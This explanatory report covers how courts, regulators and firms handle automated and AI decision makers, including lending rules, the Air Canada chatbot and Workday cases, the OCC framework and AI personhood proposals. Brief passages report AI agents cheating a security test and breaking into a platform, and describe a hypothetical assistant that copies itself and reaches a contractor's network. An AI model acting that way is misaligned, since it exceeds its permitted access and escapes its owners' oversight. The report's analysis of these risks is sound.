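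The change matters more for software than for loan officers. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that lenders will face claims only where evidence such as emails shows deliberate bias. A lender still breaks the rule if it deliberately uses a neutral factor as a stand-in for race. But if a model finds such a factor by itself, there may be no intent to prove.

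Home buyers keep more protection than other borrowers because the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, although the housing department has proposed repealing its own rule on discriminatory effects. A decorator who wants a loan for a van would have to look to state law, and lenders are challenging some of that too. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

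The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the CFPB in Washington in May 2026. It argues that the rule contradicts the Act, that the bureau skipped a required review of the effects on small businesses, and that 32 days was too short for comments. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group, both represented by NCLC, filed a second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, NCLC press release). Both cases still appear to be pending.

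### Statutes, regulations and guidance

The American reversals suggest that safeguards last if a legislature writes them into a statute. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents with a single notice. Removing the effects test from a regulation took five months from proposal to final rule, and the rule took effect three months later. The change also prompted two lawsuits. The duty to give reasons is in the Act, so only Congress can remove it.

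Guidance can change back and forth with elections. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a policy on "abusive" practices that the bureau issued in January 2020 under one president and rescinded in March 2021 under the next. The bureau issued a new policy in 2023 and withdrew it in 2025. The statute banning abusive practices stayed the same throughout.

Only four of the eleven durable safeguards come from a statute: the right to see a credit file, the right to be told the reasons for a refusal, the requirement that tanker owners show proof of funds, and the independence of accident investigators. Judges, stock exchanges, aviation agencies and an international body made the others. The FAA issued its one-in-a-billion limit as guidance. The limit has lasted since 1982 because a manufacturer needs the agency's certificate before it can sell an aircraft, and following the guidance is the surest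 way to get one. A bank, by contrast, doesn't need anyone's approval to start using a model.

Putting a safeguard into law doesn't guarantee that it will survive, either. A statute protects it from a new administration, but firms may still be able to draft around it, as British company lawyers did with the limits on a company's purpose, or leave the jurisdiction, as companies did when New York capped their capital.

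### Machinery or zeal

Safeguards that work automatically have lasted well. Circuit breakers, price bands and collision-avoidance systems act without any official deciding to enforce them, and all three are still in use. Even giving reasons for refusing credit has become partly automatic, since a lender's software can derive them from the points an applicant lost. The effects test, by contrast, required somebody to collect figures on thousands of applicants, show that a practice fell harder on one group, and argue about whether a fairer alternative would have worked as well.

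Not every automatic safeguard lasts. Chinese regulators suspended the country's market-wide circuit breaker in its first week, and an automatic rule that visibly does harm is easy to switch off. A procedure can also stay in place while the work done under it is flawed, as happened with Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS.

### Who benefits and who can complain

Another explanation is that safeguards last when the regulated firms want them. Brokers would rather have a trading halt than a crash. Pilots who report their own mistakes usually escape a penalty, and airlines learn from the reports. New York's cap on corporate capital, which did not last, gave companies no benefit.

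This may predict which parts of SR 11-7 banks will keep following without it. A bank that keeps its loans loses money if its model is wrong, so it has good reason to keep comparing forecasts with results. It has less reason to keep paying for reviewers who can overrule the sales department, or to check loans that it means to sell. Both safeguards were weak in the mortgage market before 2008.

Several durable safeguards, however, mainly cost firms money. Lenders fought the duty to give reasons for refusing credit, and no company welcomes criminal liability for its employees' crimes. People outside the regulator can enforce most of these safeguards. Refused applicants and people with errors in their credit files can sue lenders and credit bureaus, and shareholders can sue directors. SR 11-7 gave a bank's customers no such right, so nobody else could enforce it in court when the regulators withdrew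 it. Corporate criminal liability has lasted without private enforcement. It depends on prosecutors, who in 2025 chose to drop the case against Boeing.

### Why reform fades after a crisis

John Coffee, a Columbia law professor, offered a more general account in a 2012 article, *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*. He argued that the financial industry can usually block reform because it is a small, organised group with a lot at stake, while investors and taxpayers each have too little at stake to organise. A crash makes enough people angry to overcome this, and legislators act. Then the public loses interest while the industry keeps lobbying over exemptions, budgets and the detailed rules. Coffee called the resulting rise and fall in regulation a "regulatory sine curve".

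Regulators and exchanges adopted or tightened several of the safeguards in the table after a crisis, then loosened or replaced them later. Regulators wrote SR 11-7 three years after the 2008 crisis and replaced it after prolonged complaints from banks. Exchanges loosened their circuit breakers as the 1987 crash faded from memory and tightened them again after the 2010 crash.

Roberta Romano, the law professor who defended competition between states for company charters, draws nearly the opposite lesson. She argues that legislators in a crisis know little about its causes, so they adopt proposals that already existed, and that the American system then makes a bad statute very hard to repeal. She wants crisis laws to expire unless Congress reviews and renews them. Coffee objects that an expiry date would give the industry another chance to kill the law when nobody else is paying attention.

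Both accounts describe something real, because Romano mostly studies the text of statutes and Coffee studies what happens to them afterwards. Neither explains the end of the effects test very well. The test didn't begin with a financial crisis, and the public hadn't lost interest, since tens of thousands of people wrote to defend it. Lenders' groups supported its removal, but the push came from a president who opposed this kind of liability in every field, and the bureau's acting director presented the rule removing it as part of a campaign against diversity policies.

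The 737 MAX case comes closest to a test of Romano's idea. The 2020 Act's deadline for modern alerting systems worked much like an expiry date, because it forced Congress to revisit the issue two years later. As Coffee would expect, Congress gave Boeing the exemption, but in return it required safety changes to every MAX, not just the new versions.

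## How are courts, regulators and firms treating AI decision makers now?

Most American safeguards on lending software predate software that can hold a conversation or choose its own next step. Judges have mostly applied existing rules to these newer systems, which means looking for a firm to hold responsible. In the two best-known cases, the parties disagree about which firm is responsible, or whether any firm is.

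### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, the airline offered reduced fares to bereaved travellers, and someone who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied for the reduction six days later. The airline refused because its policy, which the chatbot's answer had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

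Moffatt took the dispute to the body that hears small claims in British Columbia. The facts come from its decision, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which means that a business carelessly gave a customer wrong information and the customer reasonably relied on it at a cost. Air Canada replied that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", since in effect it made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Nor had Air Canada explained why a customer should trust one of its pages over another. It had to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and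 fees. (The damages should have been $20 higher, because the written decision contains two slips in addition.)

Rivers treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own, so he did not need vicarious liability, which an employer cannot owe for software. That closes the liability gap when a chatbot gives bad information, but it may work less well if the chatbot's maker has tested it carefully. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, but an airline with good test records and a very low error rate could argue, as Tesco did, that it had taken every reasonable precaution. If that argument succeeded, the customer would bear the loss.

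The decision also carries little legal weight. National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication, said the rules on AI and corporate liability would probably not come from a small claims court.

### The software vendor in the hiring case

In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in February 2023, Derek Mobley sued the software vendor instead of the employers that used its product. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that screened applicants through Workday's platform, and got none of them. He applied to one company, Unum, at 12:55 in the morning and was rejected less than an hour later.

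US job discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on those words to let a discrimination suit against Workday proceed. She found no plausible claim that Workday was an employment agency or that it meant its tools to discriminate. But she reasoned that employers cannot escape the law by handing their hiring to an outside firm, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that they had handed part of it to Workday. As he described it, the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process by recommending some candidates to move forward", rather than applying the employers' own criteria by rote. The possible agent here is Workday, not its software.

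Much depends on whether a tool makes recommendations or applies criteria by rote. A tool that rejects everyone without a driving licence, because the employer asked for one, is like the shop till that refuses a type of card, but ranking applicants by how well they seem to fit involves a judgement that nobody at the employer made.

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends the ruling on the ground that the law requires only that a principal have the right to control its agent. Employers cannot see how Workday's models rank people, but Chang argues that they keep this right if they can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. A lawyer is likewise the client's agent, even though the client does not direct the lawyer's professional judgement.

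Workday has also tried to use the recent change in federal policy. The regulator that enforces these laws withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and judges no longer have to defer to regulators anyway. Chang thinks this does not affect the agency theory, because "agent" is in the statute and has its ordinary legal meaning. The effects test is also safer here than in lending. Congress wrote it into the main job discrimination statute, so a regulator cannot remove it as the CFPB did for credit.

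The case has grown a great deal without reaching the question of whether the software discriminated:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lin provisionally lets applicants aged 40 and over sue together |
| June 2026 | Lin lets claims under California law proceed |
| 14 September 2026 | The plaintiffs ask to represent nationwide classes of applicants |
| 10 November 2026 | Workday opposes this and asks Lin to break up the age group |
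| 9 March 2027 | Hearing on both requests |

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the first of these steps as a low bar. The June 2026 ruling may matter more for other vendors. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Lin held that under California law Workday is directly responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

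The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing staff and that the AI may therefore reproduce existing biases. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday denies this and says its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

Workday's best argument so far is that the plaintiffs lack evidence. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's position that, for the overwhelming majority, nothing shows its AI ever scored them. The disputed features are optional. By Workday's count, the applicants' statements cover 112 employers that had switched one on and nearly 500 that had not, and both groups rejected applicants or never replied. The data the plaintiffs obtained does not record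 age, so their expert could not analyse it.

Credit applicants had the same difficulty in the 1970s, when lenders held the figures that plaintiffs needed. American lenders have since had to give reasons for refusing credit, but no general rule requires employers to explain rejections. If rejected job applicants had a right to know whether software had ranked them, the 15,000 would already know whether they belonged in the case.

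### Bank examiners and "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC, which supervises America's national banks, gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use advanced AI. It partly fills the gap left in April, when regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on models. The OCC calls the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order published in October. According to a footnote, the term covers whatever the law previously called artificial intelligence, together with its promise and "rapidly advancing capabilities". It therefore includes systems that draft internal memos, and does not imply that banks are using machines cleverer than people.

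The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six headings. Two of them appear twice.

| Heading | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if its output is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human control, in or on the loop; management of model risk; legal compliance; data governance; cybersecurity; privacy |
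| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human control, in or on the loop; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

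A person "in the loop" usually approves each action before it takes effect, while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. In the second arrangement, the system's decision stands unless the person intervenes, which has the weaknesses that Bainbridge described.

The framework's most useful idea is that examiners may rank systems by the consequences of a failure, how much freedom to act the bank has handed over ("transfer of agency"), and the degree of human oversight, instead of by how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments could be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Knight Capital's router is good evidence for this, since its old, simple code ruined the firm. The April guidance had excluded fixed-rule software.

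Rating systems by their consequences can leave them with weak controls if the rating is too low. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation on the 737 MAX too low, which led to weaker requirements. A bank that rated its own payments agent as minor would likewise give itself light controls unless an examiner disputed the rating. The OCC also states the principle tentatively, saying that risk classification "may" rest on consequences and that controls "could" become stricter as the stakes rise.

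Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. If an AI system approves bad loans, that counts as credit risk, and if it breaks down during the working day, that counts as operational risk. A good argument for this approach is that a single "AI" category could lump together a drafting assistant and a payments agent. Regulators made a similar mistake before 2008, when they treated all AAA-rated debt as equally safe, although the rating covered both company bonds and complicated bundles of mortgages (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025).

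But the OCC also says that banks need not add up their AI risk across categories. If a bank used one supplier's model to screen loans, spot fraud and answer customers, a fault in that model would appear as three small problems in three departments, and nobody would be responsible for noticing that they had the same cause. An inventory of systems by supplier would be enough to catch this, without any new category.

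It is also unclear how much force the framework will have. It guides examiners but imposes no rules on banks, and the OCC expects to revise it regularly. An American Banker opinion piece about the April guidance had asked whether a bank could name one person, rather than a committee, accountable for each of its AI agents. The new framework includes accountability as a component, so examiners at least have a reason to ask the same question. According to a footnote, the OCC wrote the document with AI's help, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

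### The European list

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, unless the software is used to detect fraud. The list also includes screening job applicants, so it would cover tools like Workday's.

The supplier of a high-risk credit system must assess its risks, check its training data, document how it works, ensure that it keeps logs and design it so that a person can oversee it. The Act specifically requires that the overseer be able to stay aware of automation bias. A lender using the system must assign competent people to oversee it, tell applicants that it is being used, and assess its effect on their rights before first using it. Applicants can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The supplier checks its own compliance with no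 outside body involved, which is closer to America's old scoring rules than to aircraft certification. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm.

These duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Until then, the *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* rulings under the GDPR are the main European protection for people refused credit by software.

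The European and American approaches would treat some systems differently. An agent that moves a bank's own money between accounts is not on the EU's list, but an examiner following the OCC's framework could rank it among the most dangerous. A small lender's scoring model is high-risk in Europe however few people it affects. A list in a statute is harder for a new government to withdraw than a framework like the OCC's, and easier to enforce, because a supplier cannot argue that its credit model is harmless. But the list will miss uses that legislators did not foresee in 2024, and the sixteen-month delay shows that firms can delay even a statute.

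### What the firms propose

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). The draft puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Models would have to accept being shut down, and would have to let a task fail rather than get around a rule to finish it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Nobody outside the company can enforce the code, a weakness it shares with the guidance that until recently applied to American banks.

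Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggested in October that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders, who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any point in a task. The comparison is useful because firms already know how to limit insiders' access, require a second approval and keep records. It is less useful for discipline, since a model has no salary or freedom to lose. People who can stop a system also need a plan for doing so, which Knight's engineers lacked.

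In November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about leaving life-critical decisions to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued publicly for keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

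Anthropic replied that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between AI that governs a society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car (Newsweek, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). Axios stood by its story, which was about the opinions of some employees and is therefore weak evidence of the company's policy.

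Amodei's distinction matches existing law well. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the car does the driving, but ministers decide which cars may do so and on what conditions. The distinction is harder to maintain when many firms each hand over a task. Lenders who adopted underwriting software one by one seem to have influenced house prices across whole counties, though no one decided that the software should do so.

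### Ruling out personhood

Courts, regulators and firms all assume that a person or company is responsible for each AI system. Legislators and scholars are debating whether the law should ever treat the system itself as a person.

The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and natural features such as rivers. Under Ohio's proposed House Bill 469, no AI system "shall be granted the status of person", and no one would be allowed to treat one as conscious.

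*Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett 2026), a paper for an American think tank, supports measures of this kind. Ehrett expects that personhood would shield AI companies from liability and entrench their political power, and he would rather have judges treat AI as a tool under ordinary product liability law. He also points out that these laws may not stop AI from gaining much of the protection of a person if a company's free-speech rights cover what its AI produces. When a teenager killed himself after using a Character.AI chatbot, his parents sued, and the company's lawyers argued that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers".

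The laws also don't prevent AI from running a company. Under *Salomon*, a company is a legal person even if its members are only nominal, and someone could own one while an AI system made all its decisions. Delaware requires directors to be human, but a human director can approve whatever the software proposes.

### Companies run by AI

Some scholars would make that arrangement official. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheaper agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these systems used a defence contractor's network. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and no one can say which system approved the connection.

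The article says the law needs to link each action to a human who can answer for it ("thin identity") and to tell AI agents apart, so that a penalty lands on the one that misbehaved ("thick identity"). It proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company owned by identified humans and run by AI systems. The A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An action would count as the company's only if it carried a secure digital certificate. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other agents, much as a bank lets a clerk approve loans up to a limit.

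The certificate would solve the thin problem because every certified action could be traced to an owner. Arbel and colleagues theorize that the thick problem would solve itself over time. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp would hold both. Its managers would therefore share control only with agents that have the same aims, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources and disappear. Those that survived would behave like single agents with consistent goals, and would avoid causing harm because paying damages would reduce their resources. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough firms to adopt the form voluntarily, so they also consider making it compulsory.

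The proposal to register owners and certify actions is more convincing than the claim that A-corps would respond to lawsuits. Registration and certification would help regardless of what goals AI systems turn out to have. A-corps would respond to lawsuits only if they had something to lose, and owners of dangerous businesses have often avoided having much at stake.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a scheme by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard that sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. The group borrowed the scheme from medieval English law, which sorted canines the same way.

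| | Has an accountable owner | Has no accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives wrong advice | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: software that helps decide which emergency patients come first | Wolf: agents that earn money and create further agents with nobody in control |

New York City's chatbot for businesses told them they could take a share of workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. The city is responsible for what its chatbot says, as Air Canada was for its own.

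A related article, *Charter of the AI Forest*, by Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and colleagues, proposes remedies for each kind of agent. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), an agent with an owner would carry a "digital collar" identifying the owner and describing what the agent can do. An agent with no identifiable owner could become a company, and would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. The article suggests that ownerless agents might choose this because they would otherwise have no access.

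Congress did something similar when it required tanker owners to prove they could pay for a spill before entering American waters. That rule has lasted because the authorities control the ports. The internet has millions of entry points, and the plan would fail if enough of them admitted agents without a collar. It's also unclear how many wolves exist. Farrar's example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents surprised their makers, but they were loose pit bulls rather than wolves, because everyone knows who made them.

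### Who pays when the company is empty

Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, has made the most specific objection to these companies, and Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarizes it. He treats personhood as a grant of limited liability. Creating another AI entity costs almost nothing, so an owner can divide a business among as many as she likes.

Suppose an owner runs 100 agents, each with a 1% chance every year of causing $1 million of harm, and that spending $5,000 on an agent would remove its risk. The expected harm is $10,000 per agent, so the precaution is worth taking. If one company with $2 million runs all the agents, it can expect to pay victims about $900,000 a year, so it will spend $500,000 on precautions. If she instead puts each agent in its own company with $20,000, the total capital is the same, but an accident costs her only $20,000.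 Her expected loss is then $200 per agent, and she will not spend $5,000 to avoid it. William Carlton split his taxi business among companies in the same way, though he had to buy cabs for them.

This example assumes that accidents are independent, and Zucca's second objection is that real ones might not be. If all the agents run on the same model, one defect can cause harm through all of them at once, and insurance cannot spread the risk. Capital rules may not help, because insurance regulators commonly require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared defect that would cause harm once in 250 years falls outside that requirement, so fixing it might not reduce the capital an owner has to hold.

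Only the developer can fix such a defect, but under current rules it bears a small fraction of the harm. Zucca compares the developer to a lender that sells its mortgages. Rules made after the financial crisis require sellers of pooled loans to keep at least 5% of the risk, but he calculates that an AI developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that its model's users cannot pay. A 5% stake would also have been too small to make the invented lender start checking applicants again, since it stopped once it had sold 70% of its loans.

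Zucca would accept limited liability for AI companies if the law added up the debts of all the entities under common control, and if developers paid for harm from defects in their models and held capital to cover it. An A-corp would at least make the first condition possible, because its owners would be on a register.

Simon Chesterman argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that no system has to, and for now none should. He accepts that companies are also artificial persons, but thinks the comparison fails because a company is a group of humans, whereas even the makers of an AI system may not understand how it works.

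He also denies that AI needs personhood to do business. Under a model law called the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, American states have long recognised contracts that software makes for its user, and the Singapore judges in *Quoine* bound a firm to its program's trades without treating the program as a person. He describes a middle option between full personhood and an outright ban, in which an AI system could act for a human in limited fields, such as trading or logistics, but never in its own name. He leaves open using ordinary company structures for AI, provided any limit on liability is transparent.

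This fits the cases judges have decided. Air Canada and Quoine were both easy to find and able to pay. Chesterman's middle option requires the system to act for a human or a firm, so it offers little to someone injured by an agent whose owner can't be traced. For that person, the digital collar would matter more than any decision about personhood.

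## How far can the precedents guide decisions about advanced AI?

Zucca compares AI developers to mortgage lenders, and Microsoft's chief executive compares models to powerful insiders. Such comparisons save time because lawyers already understand the rules for the older cases. They can also mislead, because the older cases may be a poor sample or advanced AI may differ from them in important ways.

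### Four cases that mostly worked out

Corporations, credit scores, trading programs and autopilots are all still in use. Comparisons like this one rarely include decision makers that institutions abandoned. In 2016, for example, Australia's government began sending automated debt notices to welfare recipients, based on their average income over a year instead of what they had earned each fortnight. It conceded in 2019 that such debts were unlawful and later agreed to refund more than A$700 million. If that scheme replaced autopilots among the four precedents, the record would look considerably worse.

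The sample of precedents is also skewed towards fields that keep good records. Airlines, banks and exchanges keep logs and answer to investigators, and both practices are safeguards, so the fields where institutions coped worst have probably left the least evidence.

Four is also a very small sample. If institutions failed to absorb half of all non-human decision makers, four cases drawn at random would still all be successes one time in 16. The failures within the four cases are therefore better evidence than the successes. No number of safe landings proves that the next kind of system will be safe, but the single example of Knight Capital is enough to prove that a firm can set a sensible limit and have nothing that enforces it.

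Hindsight makes the missing safeguard look obvious. The SEC started from Knight's loss and worked backwards to the old code on its servers, but other brokers presumably left old code on theirs and lost nothing. A Boeing employee asked in 2015 whether MCAS could survive the failure of one sensor, and people now quote the question because of the crashes. A large aircraft programme produces many such questions, most of them about things that turn out fine. To estimate the time and money needed to act on all of them, we would have to count the harmless ones too, and accident reports don't provide that count.

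*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes a related problem with analogies, the "analogy trap", in which lawmakers fit a new thing into a familiar category and lose sight of whatever the category leaves out. American tax officials, for example, treat Bitcoin as property, while futures regulators treat it as a commodity. With AI, privacy law focuses on harm to an individual and product law on the moment of sale, so neither does much to address what many systems do together. The paper instead proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, states and enterprises, without claiming that the systems are conscious. That is also an analogy, borrowed from constitutions that divide power, and those constitutions rely on officials who defend their own authority.

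### No fixed job

An autopilot holds a course and a credit score ranks borrowers. Because each has one job, engineers can list the ways an autopilot might fail, and statisticians can test a credit score on past cases. Boeing rated the severity of one failure too low, but its engineers knew what the system was for. An AI agent may book flights in the morning and rewrite a payments program in the afternoon, so nobody can list in advance all the ways it could fail.

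Corporations are the closest precedent, and legislators failed to hold them to a stated purpose because company lawyers kept writing broader ones. An AI developer required to declare an intended purpose could also write a broad one. Limits on particular powers, such as how much money an agent can move or which computers it can reach, look more promising. An automatic check can apply those limits whatever the agent is trying to do, as brokers' order checks already do for trading programs.

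An AI system's generality also affects the people whose work it takes over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that earlier machines automated narrow tasks, so people could move to harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. AI systems can increasingly do both. When software took over routine mortgages in the 1990s, underwriters could still review the doubtful ones. A system that also handled the doubtful ones better than they could would leave them without that work to move to.

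### Copies without a register

A bank needs years to train another experienced loan officer, but it can run another copy of a model as soon as it pays for the computing. Corporations are again the closest precedent, since anyone can register a second company cheaply. However, a new company goes on a public register, unlike a copy of a program.

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), the law professor Frank Fagan considers programs that can't be traced to an owner. He imagines a newsletter that gathers articles, emails subscribers, collects payments and pays its own bills. If the record of its owner disappeared, the newsletter would keep running, and because nobody could tax its profits, it could undercut rivals who pay tax. Fagan would apply the old rule that abandoned property belongs to whoever takes it first. The first person to gain access to the program and take custody of it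 would own it and owe the tax. Where capture costs more than the program is worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty.

This works much better for a profitable newsletter than for a harmful agent. Few people will volunteer to own a liability, and even a generous bounty doesn't help the people the agent injured before someone caught it.

### A thousand deciders or one

Copying changes how errors add up. If a thousand loan officers each decide one case a day, and each is wrong 1% of the time independently of the others, they make an average of 10 errors a day. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around that average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. The officers make between 7 and 13 errors on nearly three days in four, and 20 or more on about one day in 300.

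If one model replaced the officers and got every decision right on 99 days out of 100 and every decision wrong on the other, the average would still be 10 errors a day, but all 1,000 errors would fall on a single day.

Real systems fall somewhere in between. If a shared model makes its mistakes on unusual individual files, it will still make about 10 errors across a thousand different applicants. Errors cluster when they have a common cause, such as a fall in house prices of a kind absent from the model's training data. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two decisions, the standard deviation of the number of errors becomes √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 999ρ)).

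| Correlation between any two errors | Average errors a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent officers) | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 (one model, one common cause) | 10 | 99.5 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two lenders, but it more than triples the spread. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's evidence on house prices suggests that partial sharing can matter too.

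Ordinary checks also become less effective. An auditor who samples 100 of the officers' decisions has a 63% chance of finding at least one error, but if she samples 100 of the shared model's decisions, she will find none on 99 days out of 100. Second opinions lose value too. If three independent lenders each wrongly refuse 1% of good applicants, all three will refuse only one good applicant in a million. If they share a model and therefore make the same mistakes, all three will refuse one in 100. A firm that uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work has the same problem. Airbus reduced this risk by buying flight computers from different makers.

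A large benefit of sharing a decision system is that one correction repairs every copy. Whether this outweighs the risk of every copy failing at once depends on how well everyone else can absorb the damage. Lenders could reopen a thousand wrong refusals the following week, but nobody could undo the stock market crash of October 1987, when many funds followed similar selling rules on the same afternoon.

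### Change faster than the rules

Trading programs act faster than people can, but a firm may run the same program for years. Advanced AI systems themselves change quickly, and AI companies now replace their leading models within months. Lenders typically re-estimate a credit scorecard every couple of years, and the FAA, which certified the first 737 in 1967, was still assessing changes to that design half a century later.

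Safeguards have come much more slowly. Exchanges adopted circuit breakers a year after the 1987 crash, and bank regulators issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk, three years after the 2008 financial crisis. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and will apply the rules on credit models from December 2027. At that pace, a rule written in response to a failure takes effect after firms have replaced the system that failed.

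None of the four cases is a good precedent for this. The mortgage market comes closest, because lenders' behaviour changed faster than anyone updated the default models. Kulveit and colleagues add that slow-changing rules favour AI over human workers, because employers must meet minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes for people but face few equivalent costs for AI systems.

### Supervisors who know less

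In Freddie Mac's test, software was already better than the people whose judgment it replaced. Lenders could still supervise it, because after a few years they could see whether each borrower had paid. Firms may soon let AI decide questions that never get as clear an answer, such as whether a safety test was thorough enough.

American administrative law has dealt for about a century with the problem of overseeing decision makers who know more than their overseers. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, observes that Congress creates expert agencies because it lacks their knowledge, and that the judges who review their decisions lack it too. Agencies can also drift from their purpose, for instance if an industry captures its regulator. Congress must therefore give each agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit when it delegates a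 question of major importance. The agency has to consider the evidence, answer public comments and give the actual reasons for its decision, not ones its lawyers thought of later. These requirements allow a judge who can't tell whether a pollution limit is correct to check whether the agency ignored much of the evidence.

Caputo suggests using AI within similar bounds. An AI system might work out how capable a model has to be before its maker must run comprehensive risk tests, as long as people gave the system clear guidance and an accountable person accepted or rejected its answer. It might also decide where a company's testers should look for weaknesses, with a person approving any large shift in their focus. People could keep other decisions for themselves, such as those about the military use of autonomous AI.

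All of this depends on the stated reasons being the real ones. When an agency invents a reason, its emails and staff can reveal that. The reasons a model states may have little to do with what produced its answer. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's inner workings and intermediate reasoning will give judges a better guarantee that its reasons are real than they have with human agencies. That would improve on the precedent, but nobody has yet shown that these tools are reliable enough.

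### Goals against the supervisor's wishes

MCAS pushed against the pilots of two aircraft because it was applying a rule to false data, not because it had a goal that they were blocking. Credit scores and ordinary trading programs don't have such goals either. Among these precedents, only corporations have pursued goals that the people supervising them opposed, and they have often succeeded, as when they left New York to escape its limits on corporations.

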